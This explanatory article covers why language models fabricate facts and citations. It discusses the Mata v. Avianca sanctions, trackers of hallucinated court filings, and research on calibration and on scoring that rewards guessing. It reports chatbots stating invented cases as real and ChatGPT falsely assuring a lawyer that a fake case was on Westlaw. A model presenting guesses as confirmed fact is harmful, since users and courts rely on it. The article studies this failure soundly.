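# When language models do not know that they do not know: fabricated answers, fluent wording and the people who rely on them

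## What a fabricated answer is, and why it reads like a correct one

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, what text should come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on such models, and most of what they write about well-documented subjects is accurate. But sometimes a model produces a fact, a quotation or a source that does not exist, in the same confident prose as the rest of its answer. Lawyers have filed briefs that rely on cases no court ever decided, and *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) cites an investigation that found that nearly 300 papers accepted at three major language-processing conferences had at least one nonexistent reference.

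A fabrication is specific content of this kind that a model makes up and presents as fact. Models differ widely in how often they do this. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten models and found that the share of fabricated references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two GPT-5 models also listed fewer references for the same prompts (about 3,300 and 3,600, against 5,400 to 9,100 for the others), so their lower rates may come partly from stopping earlier.

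### How a model writes

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token often covers three or four characters, but common sequences and numbers are typically single tokens (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A sampling procedure picks one token, usually one of the likelier ones, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the computation with the longer text.

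The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the step with the phrase "So long and thanks for". In its example, "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" has 0.33, and a few other words share the remainder. If the sampler picks "all", the reader sees the word without its probability. A word chosen at 0.99 looks the same as one chosen at 0.03, unless the software has an extra feature for displaying probabilities.

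The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and this is where it acquires grammar, style and most of its facts. Post-training is the further training that turns the result into an assistant, one that answers questions and follows instructions. Neither stage gives the model a table in which to look things up. Whatever it has retained about court cases sits in the same mass of numerical parameters as its grammar, and it comes out by the same token-by-token procedure. (Developers can connect a model to a search engine or a database, which changes the picture. What follows concerns a model working from its parameters alone.)

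### A citation, slot by slot

American lawyers cite cases in a rigid format. Suffolk University's *Bluebook Guide for Law Students* gives the template: the two parties, a volume number, a reporter (a series of books that collects court decisions), a page, and then the court and year in parentheses. *How to Find a Case with the Citation* (Dingledy, 2024) explains the example *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954). The case begins on page 483 of volume 347 of *United States Reports*, and the court decided it in 1954.

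Now take a second citation, invented here for illustration. There is no such case:

> *Hallworth v. Denby Freight Co.*, 431 F.3d 872 (7th Cir. 2005) [invented]

Suppose a user asks a model for a federal appeals decision on a carrier's liability for spoiled cargo, and the model is partway through writing this answer.

The party names come first in the citation. Citation rules drop given names and surplus company designations, so the name on either side of "v." is nearly always a surname or a firm. This pattern is extremely common in the model's training data. Hundreds of surnames would fit the first position, and any company name that suggests transporting goods would fit the second.

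The model writes the volume number next. Suppose that in the *Brown* citation it gives "347" a probability of 0.97, because the training text paired that name with that number many times. (The probabilities in this example are illustrative.) No text ever paired *Hallworth* with a number. The model still computes a distribution, because that is all it does at each step, but the probability is spread out, say over fifty volume numbers at 0.02 each. The sampler picks one of the fifty, "431".

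The reporter is easy to predict because the user asked for a federal appeals case. The third series of the *Federal Reporter*, "F.3d", covers federal appellate opinions from 1993 onwards, according to Georgetown Law Library's *Case Law Research Guide*. A model trained on many such citations will put most of its probability on "F.3d" or its predecessor, "F.2d". The page number is harder to predict than the volume, because a volume has many hundreds of pages and any of them would look right. The court is easier, since there are only a dozen or so candidates.

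When the model reaches the year, the text it is continuing already includes "431 F.3d". Real citations to volumes around 431 carry the year 2005, so the model gives "2005" a high probability, and the invented citation is internally consistent. A lawyer who knew roughly when volume 431 appeared would find the date reassuring. Each choice makes later choices that fit it more likely, whether or not the earlier one had any factual basis.

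The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step. If the model gives the correct volume and the correct page for *Brown* a probability of 0.97 each, it gets both right about 94% of the time. If *Hallworth* were a real but obscure case whose true volume was among the fifty candidates, with a thousand equally likely pages, the model would get both right about once in 50,000 attempts. The two citations have the same punctuation and italics, and look equally like they came from a book.

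### Form from many examples, content from few

The model learns the form of a citation from every citation in its training text, but it can learn the content of a particular citation only from the places where that citation appears, and there may be few or none. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between recurring regularities such as grammar and spelling, which models get right, and one-off details, which they often do not.

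Niimi's experiment shows the line running through the middle of a single reference. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, working without a search tool, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics, and checked all 100 records by hand. The prompt told the model to leave a field empty if unsure of it. Fifteen records were entirely correct. Seventeen matched no known paper. The other 68 pointed to a real paper but had something wrong in the details, and Niimi went through those field by field, comparing accuracy with the number of times other authors had cited the paper. (The citation count stands in for how often a record occurs in the training text.)

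Titles and first authors became more accurate fairly early as citation counts rose. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers were unreliable even for well-known papers, and the accuracy of the year was essentially unrelated to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model supplies a year typical of the topic, much as the imaginary model above supplied 2005. The model began to recall whole records almost verbatim at around 1,250 citations. These results come from one model, one field and a small sample, so the exact thresholds are uncertain, but most court opinions are presumably repeated far less often than papers with that many citations.

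Kalai and colleagues point out, however, that rarity alone would not predict so many false references, because publications are mentioned in many places (journal references, personal web pages, CVs). They suggest that a neural network may simply be poor at storing this kind of record, and less reliable than a database built from the same text. Some of Niimi's errors fit that suggestion. One record, matched to a paper with over 19,000 citations, listed the right authors under the title of a nonexistent paper, which mixed their work with the wording of survey articles, even though this material was common in the model's training data.

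### The birthday test

Asking a model the same question several times can show that its probability is spread over many answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, then a state-of-the-art open model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt asked for a day and month only if the model knew them. On three separate attempts in May 2025, it returned 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

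Any one of those answers looks like a retrieved fact when read alone, but comparing them suggests that they were very likely draws from a wide distribution. Researchers use output consistency, meaning how often a model repeats an answer when asked the same question again, to learn about probabilities that the text does not show.

The model also failed to abstain, which means declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know", even though the prompt explicitly allowed it. Three attempts at one question are too few to measure how often this happens, but the behaviour was not limited to one model or one month. In November 2025 the same researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and got three different expansions, all wrong. One was an investment fund supposedly listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

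Checking whether a model gives the same answer each time catches only some errors. Farquhar and colleagues reserve the word "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the right mutation on one run and a neighbouring one on the next. An error that the model picked up from its training text, such as a popular misconception, is very likely to be the same every time, so repeating the question will not expose it.

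Printing each token's probability beside it wouldn't help much either. Farquhar and colleagues explain that this number combines uncertainty about an answer's meaning with uncertainty about its wording. A model might split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" while assigning none to any other city. A volume number is unusual in largely avoiding this problem, because there is only one normal way to write it.

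### What counts as a hallucination

A model's falsehoods are usually called hallucinations, but the term has two definitions. Kalai and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want to restrict the word to confident errors, meaning false information given without appropriate qualification. If a model gives a wrong date but hedges, as in "It may be 3 July, but I am not sure", the answer is a hallucination under the first definition but not the second. The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues is somewhat closer to the second definition, since its abstract refers to "confident, plausible falsehoods".

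Under the first definition, a model that is unsure of an answer can avoid the risk of hallucinating only by abstaining, while under the second it can also give the answer and state its doubt. Yona and colleagues require the stated doubt to match the model's internal confidence in that particular answer. They call this faithful uncertainty. A model that adds "I could be mistaken" to every sentence does not meet this requirement, and its readers learn nothing from the phrase.

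Fabrication is narrower than hallucination on the broad definition, which covers any plausible falsehood. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 across ten trials. Those answers were plausible and false, but the model did not make up a person, a document or an event. A nonexistent court case is a fabrication on any reading, and it is usually a hallucination on both definitions because models normally state it without a hedge.

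### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two measures of how well a model states its doubts. Calibration is how closely the model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the stated confidence separates individual correct answers from incorrect ones.

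Yona and colleagues show the difference with the extreme example of a model that gives 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a lawyer with 100 of its citations, 40 of them false, can't tell which 40 to throw out because they all carry the same number. Conversely, a model that gave 52% confidence to each of its right answers and 51% to each of its wrong ones would be badly calibrated, since its 52% answers would always be right. Yet the lawyer could find every error by rejecting the answers marked 51%.

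The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Suppose a model gives three right answers, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two wrong ones, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.4. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.5 against 0.7), so the AUROC is five sixths, or about 0.83. A perfect score is 1.0. The model that always gives 60% confidence scores 0.5, the same as chance, because every pair is a tie.

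The method that Farquhar and colleagues built on comparing repeated answers averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, which means it ranked a right answer above a wrong one about four times in five. Psychologists who study how well people judge their own knowledge call this ability to tell right answers from wrong ones "sensitivity". *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes language models' sensitivity as generally weak to moderate.

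### Three views of the problem

Researchers disagree about why models fabricate answers. Kalai and colleagues mainly blame the incentives. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who train and select for high scores end up with models that guess. They would fix this by changing the scoring. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. Yona and colleagues are more doubtful, conjecturing that models cannot reliably tell their errors from their correct answers. If so, a model could become reliable by abstaining only if it also withheld a great many correct answers.

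A third view is that answers have to be checked against outside sources rather than by the model itself. For court cases, a reader can enter the volume, reporter and page in one of several databases that Dingledy lists, including Google Scholar and Court Listener, and see what is there. But people may not do this because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking or judgement.

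The views differ on three questions that evidence can at least partly settle. The first is whether the network's internal state indicates that "431" is a guess when the sampler picks it, and how reliably. The second is whether newer models make fewer errors because they have learned more facts or because they have become better at stopping when they lack the facts. The third is whether readers notice when a model expresses doubt, and whether they ever look up the case.

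## Fabricated citations in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of fabricated citations, a lawyer looked up one of the citations and could not find it, but his firm put it before the judge anyway. On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel issued a 34-page order punishing two New York lawyers and their firm. He drew on sworn testimony and the lawyer's own prompts, so the order shows in unusual detail how a chatbot's fabrications ended up in a court filing.

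### *Mata v. Avianca*, step by step

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because it had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT. He knew of it from press reports and family conversations and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

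Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy had this effect. It produced general statements about the law and no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings, and more cases. ChatGPT responded with summaries and excerpts of decisions that no court had issued. Schwartz quoted from the excerpts without having the full text of any of the decisions.

On 1 March his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the brief, because Schwartz could not practise in that court. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases it cited.

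Avianca's lawyers discovered the problem when they tried to read the cited cases. In their reply of 15 March, they told the court that they could not locate most of them and listed seven by name. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew the brief or explained it. The court also searched without success, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions.

On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit that Schwartz had drafted, with copies or excerpts of eight of the nine cases. ChatGPT had generated six of the eight. LoDuca stated that he could not locate the ninth, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which was cited in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the six that ChatGPT had generated.

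The six opinions had many of the features of real ones. *Varghese* carried a docket number and the names of three real federal judges, and it discussed the right treaty. But Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". It began as a wrongful-death claim by one member of the Varghese family and turned into another's complaint about an overbooked flight. A second opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent. A third listed a lawyer with the name of a former US Attorney General, Alberto R. Gonzales.

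Schwartz first admitted the fabrication on 25 May. Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He based the finding of bad faith largely on how the lawyers had behaved after Avianca's reply. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had told the truth soon after 15 March.

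### What is really printed at those pages

Castel also recorded what is actually at the locations given in the invented citations. His findings allow a rough check on the slot-by-slot account of how a model writes a citation. The last three cases in the table appear only inside the fake *Varghese* opinion.

| Invented case | Invented citation | Real decision at that place |
|---|---|---|
| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* | 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *J.D. v. Azar* (D.C. Cir. 2019) |
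| *Miller v. United Airlines* | 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | *Greenleaf v. Garlock* (3d Cir. 1999) |
| *Petersen v. Iran Air* | 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | *United States v. ISS Marine Services* (D.D.C. 2012) |
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.* | 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* (11th Cir. 1984) |
| *Gen. Wire Spring Co. v. O'Neal Steel* | 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | *United States v. Clerkley* (4th Cir. 1977) |
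| *Zaunbrecher v. Transocean* | 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | *Witt v. Metropolitan Life* (11th Cir. 2014) |

The year is right for the volume in all six rows, but the court is right in only three. The volume number nearly determines the year, as in the *Hallworth* example, but not the court, because one volume collects decisions from many courts. None of the party names match. Six citations from an early version of ChatGPT are a small sample, but this is the pattern to expect if the model chooses each part of a citation to fit the parts before it.

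### Asking the chatbot whether the case was real

Screenshots from Schwartz's phone show that he also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the major commercial databases of American law.

He gave the court two accounts of this exchange. In May he presented the replies as assurances from ChatGPT that its material was reliable. In June he said that he had asked only after Judge Castel's order of 4 May, when he already suspected the answer, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion. Castel counted the shifting accounts against him. The exchange is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot's reassurance caused the filing.

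It is a good illustration of why the reassurance had no value. A model working from its parameters alone cannot open Westlaw and look. It answers a question about *Varghese* the same way it produced *Varghese*, and the conversation it is continuing already contains the case's name, citation and facts. Published federal appeals decisions are routinely on Westlaw, so "it is on Westlaw" is a likely thing to write next. The confirmation comes from the same source as the original error, and agreement between the two is hardly evidence at all. (Repeating the birthday question was more informative because each attempt was separate, which gave the answers a chance to differ.)

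Schwartz knew of free websites that display a decision when a user enters its citation. He had entered the citation for *Varghese* and found nothing, which was better evidence than ChatGPT's word. He testified that he explained this away by supposing the case might be unpublished or hard to access, although the citation was to the *Federal Reporter*, a series of published decisions.

### The count of known cases

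The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) had guessed that the publicity around *Mata* would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later he linked to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of 116 similar incidents from 12 countries. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, compiles the database from court and tribunal decisions that deal with material invented by AI.

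His total grew from 116 on 25 May 2025 to 1,398 on 8 May 2026. Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, recorded 2,184 on 10 October, of which 1,492 were American. Robert (2026) reported the newest figure, 2,334, on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

Each entry in Charlotin's database is a court decision, which may deal with a single false citation or with two dozen. Charlotin includes a decision if the court did more than mention AI in passing and stated or implied that one side's material was hallucinated. He also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed, which he describes as a judgement call. A few entries involve no invented authority. In one Dutch tax appeal, the taxpayer offered a ChatGPT list of cars supposedly comparable to a Ferrari 812 Superfast, and the court declined to accept it as evidence of the car's value.

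The database's total is a minimum count of fabrications in court filings. A case enters the database only if somebody notices the problem, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Opponents miss fabrications, lawsuits settle, and many rulings never appear online. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counts about 720 of 1,058 American entries in federal courts and about 340 in state courts, although state courts hear the great majority of American lawsuits. Federal rulings are easier to search, which probably explains much of the imbalance.

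Trackers can also include cases that may not involve AI, though this error is likely smaller. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer could not explain them and denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) criticised a different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, for still listing the case as an AI incident. In 2024 Spain's Constitutional Court held that the origin of 19 invented judgments was irrelevant because the lawyer had a duty to check them either way, which is a sensible rule for discipline but leaves the cause unknown.

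### Why the count is not an error rate

Nobody can calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were AI-assisted or how many citations AI supplied. Both numbers are evidently large and growing. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), Stanford researchers saw signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier.

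Researchers can measure a rate in a controlled test because they know how many citations the model wrote. For *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a team at Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, since replaced, had a hallucination rate of 6.57%. Documents in the test had around ten citations each, so if errors were independent, about half the documents produced at that rate would contain at least one (1 − 0.9343¹⁰ ≈ 0.49). Errors probably cluster on obscure points of law, which would make the true share lower. Neither figure gives the rate in real filings, because some lawyers remove the errors before they file.

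The database has no denominator, and people read it in opposite ways. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Pamela Langham (2026) counted 11 American entries for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 up to 27 July. She sees rapid acceleration and a failure of professionalism. Charlotin, however, told Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered".

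Some of the acceleration comes from how he built the list. He started it in April 2025 and had to find the 2023 and 2024 decisions after the fact, so he may well have missed more of those. But this does not fully explain a fourteenfold rise between 2024 and 2025. More people were using the tools, and judges and opponents had also learned what to look for.

Recorded cases have fallen during 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, but part of the fall may be due to delays in finding cases. His total rose by 936 between 8 May and 23 November, which is more than the 928 cases he has logged for the period since 1 April, so at least some of the additions were older decisions that he found late. More cases will presumably be added to the recent quarters in the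 same way, which could shrink the fall from 462 to 376 a good deal. The fourth quarter's pace, roughly half that of the third, would be harder to explain by delay alone.

### Who files them

Most of the filers represent themselves (courts call them *pro se* litigants). Vaquill AI counted 885 American entries from *pro se* litigants and 587 involving lawyers, a split of about 60 to 40. UNC Law Library reported the same proportions in June. Riana Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that most people in the United States cannot afford legal representation. Free chatbots are an obvious substitute.

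Vaquill AI counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 as of early October.

Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, looked up the lawyers in 114 American cases decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Their filings came from 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than a thousand. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Five lawyers appeared more than once, including one whom courts called out in four cases within 30 days.

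Small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, and Pfefferkorn had no count of how many of them use AI without incident, so her data cannot show that small firms are more careless. The mistake is easier to make in a small firm, though, because there are fewer colleagues to read a draft and the firm may, like Schwartz's, lack a full research subscription.

The same caution applies to counts of the tools used. ChatGPT accounted for half of the 34 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample that named a tool, and for about half of the 117 such entries in Vaquill AI's later count, but it is also the most popular chatbot. Between 30 and 40 entries in the later count named a product sold specifically to lawyers, and most of the 587 entries did not name a tool.

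British counts depend heavily on what they include. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 UK cases in late October, including suspected ones. A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found at least 25 affected cases in that year's published judgments from England and Wales, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The two counts cover different places and periods, and the Bureau also included other undisclosed AI use, such as AI-written witness statements.

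### Invented cases, false quotations and misdescribed cases

Charlotin sorts the errors by type. The cited case may not exist, or it may be real but not contain the quoted words or be irrelevant to the point. In a Social Science Space analysis of more than 400 incidents up to December 2025, fabricated citations were the most common error, and misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also common.

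Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Castel's findings add up to the same totals. The court received six invented opinions, and one of them, *Varghese*, cited four more cases that do not exist. *Varghese* also attributed language to a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain it. Five of its other citations gave the correct name and page of a real case, but the case did not support the point. Two more gave the names of real decisions with the wrong citations, and used them to support a bankruptcy rule that appears in neither decision.

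Real cases that are misdescribed are harder to catch than invented ones. A database search for the *Varghese* citation turns up a different case or nothing, but a search for *In re Gandy*, 299 F.3d 489, turns up the right case, and only someone who reads the decision will learn that it concerned arbitration. In *Grant v. City of Long Beach* (2024), a federal appeals court found two nonexistent cases and about a dozen badly misrepresented ones in a brief, so it struck the brief and dismissed the appeal.

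Misdescription of a real case is also weaker evidence of AI use than a fabricated citation, which is a fairly reliable sign. Lawyers misread and oversold real cases long before chatbots existed, but very few would have invented a case, with a volume and page number.

### How far a fabrication travels

The person who signs a filing is often not the one who typed the prompt. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer and by then disbarred, got three cases from Google Bard and sent them to his own attorney, who filed them. Cohen and his attorney each assumed that the other would check the cases, or at least they misunderstood whose job it was. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a man representing himself had hired an online consultant to write his appeal cheaply. The brief had 24 case citations, at least 22 of them fabricated, and the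 man had to pay $10,000 in damages.

A user may encounter a fabricated citation without opening a chatbot. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report from November 2026 on a senior Crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

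Langham's figures also include four American entries in 2025, and four more by July 2026, in which a judge was responsible for the fabrication. These cases matter more than their number suggests, because other courts and lawyers may rely on a judge's ruling, and no opposing counsel has the job of checking it before it is issued.

Removing an invented citation may not undo its effect. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* the lawyers deleted the fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law they were cited to support. The federal court in Oregon called this a coverup. The case produced the largest sum among American entries involving lawyers, $110,204.38. Replacement citations can also be fake. Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, reported in June 2026 that lawyers for an American anti-pornography group had filed a corrected brief containing more fake cases.

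One New York lawyer, whose appeal papers contained 23 fake citations, told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. The New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the judges were unimpressed and imposed a $5,000 penalty for the fabrications. The 90% figure would not have helped a reader either, because nothing in the papers marked which citations were fake.

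The sums that courts order lawyers to pay are usually modest. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 lawyer entries, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin says that lawyers sometimes win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits.

Courts tend to punish lawyers more for how they respond when fabricated citations are found than for the original mistake. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have fined her less if she had been more forthcoming. The Supreme Court of Ohio went much further on 24 November 2026, indefinitely suspending a Cleveland lawyer.

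Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes events that closely resemble those in *Mata*. The lawyer cited four nonexistent cases in a suit against the city of Cleveland. The city's lawyers told the court, and the judge ordered her to produce the cases. She submitted 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing, she offered three other cases, some with slightly different names or from different courts, then admitted that she had used AI and could not find the originals. The federal court fined her $7,500. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing.

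The Ohio lawyer was suspended for more than citing four fake cases. The disciplinary complaint covered five client matters, including a neglected roofing dispute that ended in a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. The ruling therefore doesn't show what penalty the fake citations alone would have brought.

### Fabricated references in scholarship

Courts are better placed than most readers to catch fabricated citations, because each side has the motive and the time to look up what the other cites. Academic papers go to editors and reviewers who seldom open every reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yian Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and the archive PubMed Central. Nonexistent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, reaching a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone.

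That number is a count of individual references, while Charlotin's is a count of decisions, so the two are not directly comparable. But the audit examined the papers themselves, so it did not depend on complaints. It also estimated that moderators at the preprint servers and the journals' publication process caught only a fraction of the false references. The problem was worse in fields that had adopted AI quickly, in papers whose wording showed signs of AI assistance, and among small teams of early-career authors. The last group resembles Pfefferkorn's solo practitioners, although here too the cause could be heavier use, less checking or both.

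The invented references also gave disproportionate credit to men and to scholars who were already prominent, as one would expect if the model fills in likely author names. Presumably for the same reason, the false opinions in *Mata* carried the names of real judges and a former Attorney General. Models are less accurate when citing little-cited work, as in Niimi's experiment, so a scholar or lawyer working on a little-studied subject gets less reliable references and is also less likely to recognise a false one on sight.

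## The view that models guess because training rewards guessing

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues trace fabricated answers to two causes. Pretraining produces a model that would make things up even if every sentence it learned from were true, and post-training fails to correct this because of how developers grade their models. They prove the first claim as a theorem and support the second with an argument about incentives. Researchers have since begun to test the remedy that follows from that argument.

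### Writing is harder than judging

Language models produce some false statements because they learn from the internet and repeat its mistakes, but this familiar explanation doesn't account for all their errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model will still produce some errors even if the data it is fitted to contains none.

The proof cannot cover every possible model, because a program that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes an error, and neither does one that recites random documents from its error-free training set. But pretraining aims to match the probabilities of the language as a whole, including sentences missing from the training set, and both programs fail at this.

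Kalai and colleagues compare writing a text with answering a yes-or-no question about it: is this text valid? Imagine a pile of texts. Half are valid and occur in the same proportions as in real language, and half are plausible errors picked at random. The task, which they call Is-It-Valid, is to sort the pile. Any language model can do it, because it gives every text a probability. It labels a text valid if the probability is above a cut-off, and an error otherwise. The cut-off is 1 divided by the number of plausible errors. A model that sorts badly must also write badly:

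err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_IIV is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly.
- |V| is the number of valid texts, and |E| is the number of plausible errors.
- δ (delta) is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the cut-off and the total probability of those same texts in real language.

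If a woman's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, a model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. This label is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half the examples being labelled, so err_IIV is 0.5. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. If the model must name a date, |V|/|E| is 1/364. The bound then gives an error rate of at least 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

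The general proof considers the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. If a model labels an error valid, it has given that error a probability above the cut-off, so it will sometimes write it. If it labels valid texts as errors, it has given each of them very little probability. But when δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability below the cut-off as real language does. The few valid texts below the cut-off account for only part of that total, and the rest goes to errors.

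### Why δ is small after pretraining

With a large δ the bound would tell us nothing. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it minimises a loss that rises whenever the model gives low probability to text that actually occurs. Suppose the texts above the cut-off make up 40% of real language and the model gives them 30% in total. Multiplying all their probabilities by a number slightly above one, and rescaling so that everything still sums to one, would lower the loss. A fully trained model should have no improvement that easy left. (Mathematically, δ is the steepness of the loss as that multiplier changes.)

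A small δ is a weak kind of calibration, since even a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero. It also differs from the calibration of stated confidence, because it concerns how often the model writes things. A model that answered "I don't know" whenever it did not know someone's birthday would have a large δ, because people write that sentence far less often, but any confidence it stated could still be perfectly calibrated.

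This is why Kalai and colleagues limit the theorem to base models, meaning models after pretraining alone. They point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. The bound only implies that such a system must have a large δ. In their 2026 paper, they accept that a well-behaved assistant should be badly calibrated in this sense. OpenAI's published data on GPT-4 fit the first part of this account. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, and they matched less well after reinforcement learning. However, overconfidence would worsen the match just as abstention would.

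### Facts that appear once

The bound gives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an early version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the 2025 paper extended it to cover questions and abstentions.

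The theorem uses facts that appear only once in the training data (singletons) to estimate how many facts the data miss altogether, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if a fifth of birthday mentions are the only mention of that person's birthday, about a fifth of future mentions will concern people whose birthdays are not in the data. The theorem does not claim that models forget singletons. A model may memorise all of them and still have to guess the birthdays it never saw.

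The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If eight of ten mentions give Einstein's birthday and the other two each give a different person's, the singleton rate is 20%, although two of the three people are mentioned only once. The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, so users who ask mostly about obscure people should expect a higher error rate.

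The full bound for this case, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

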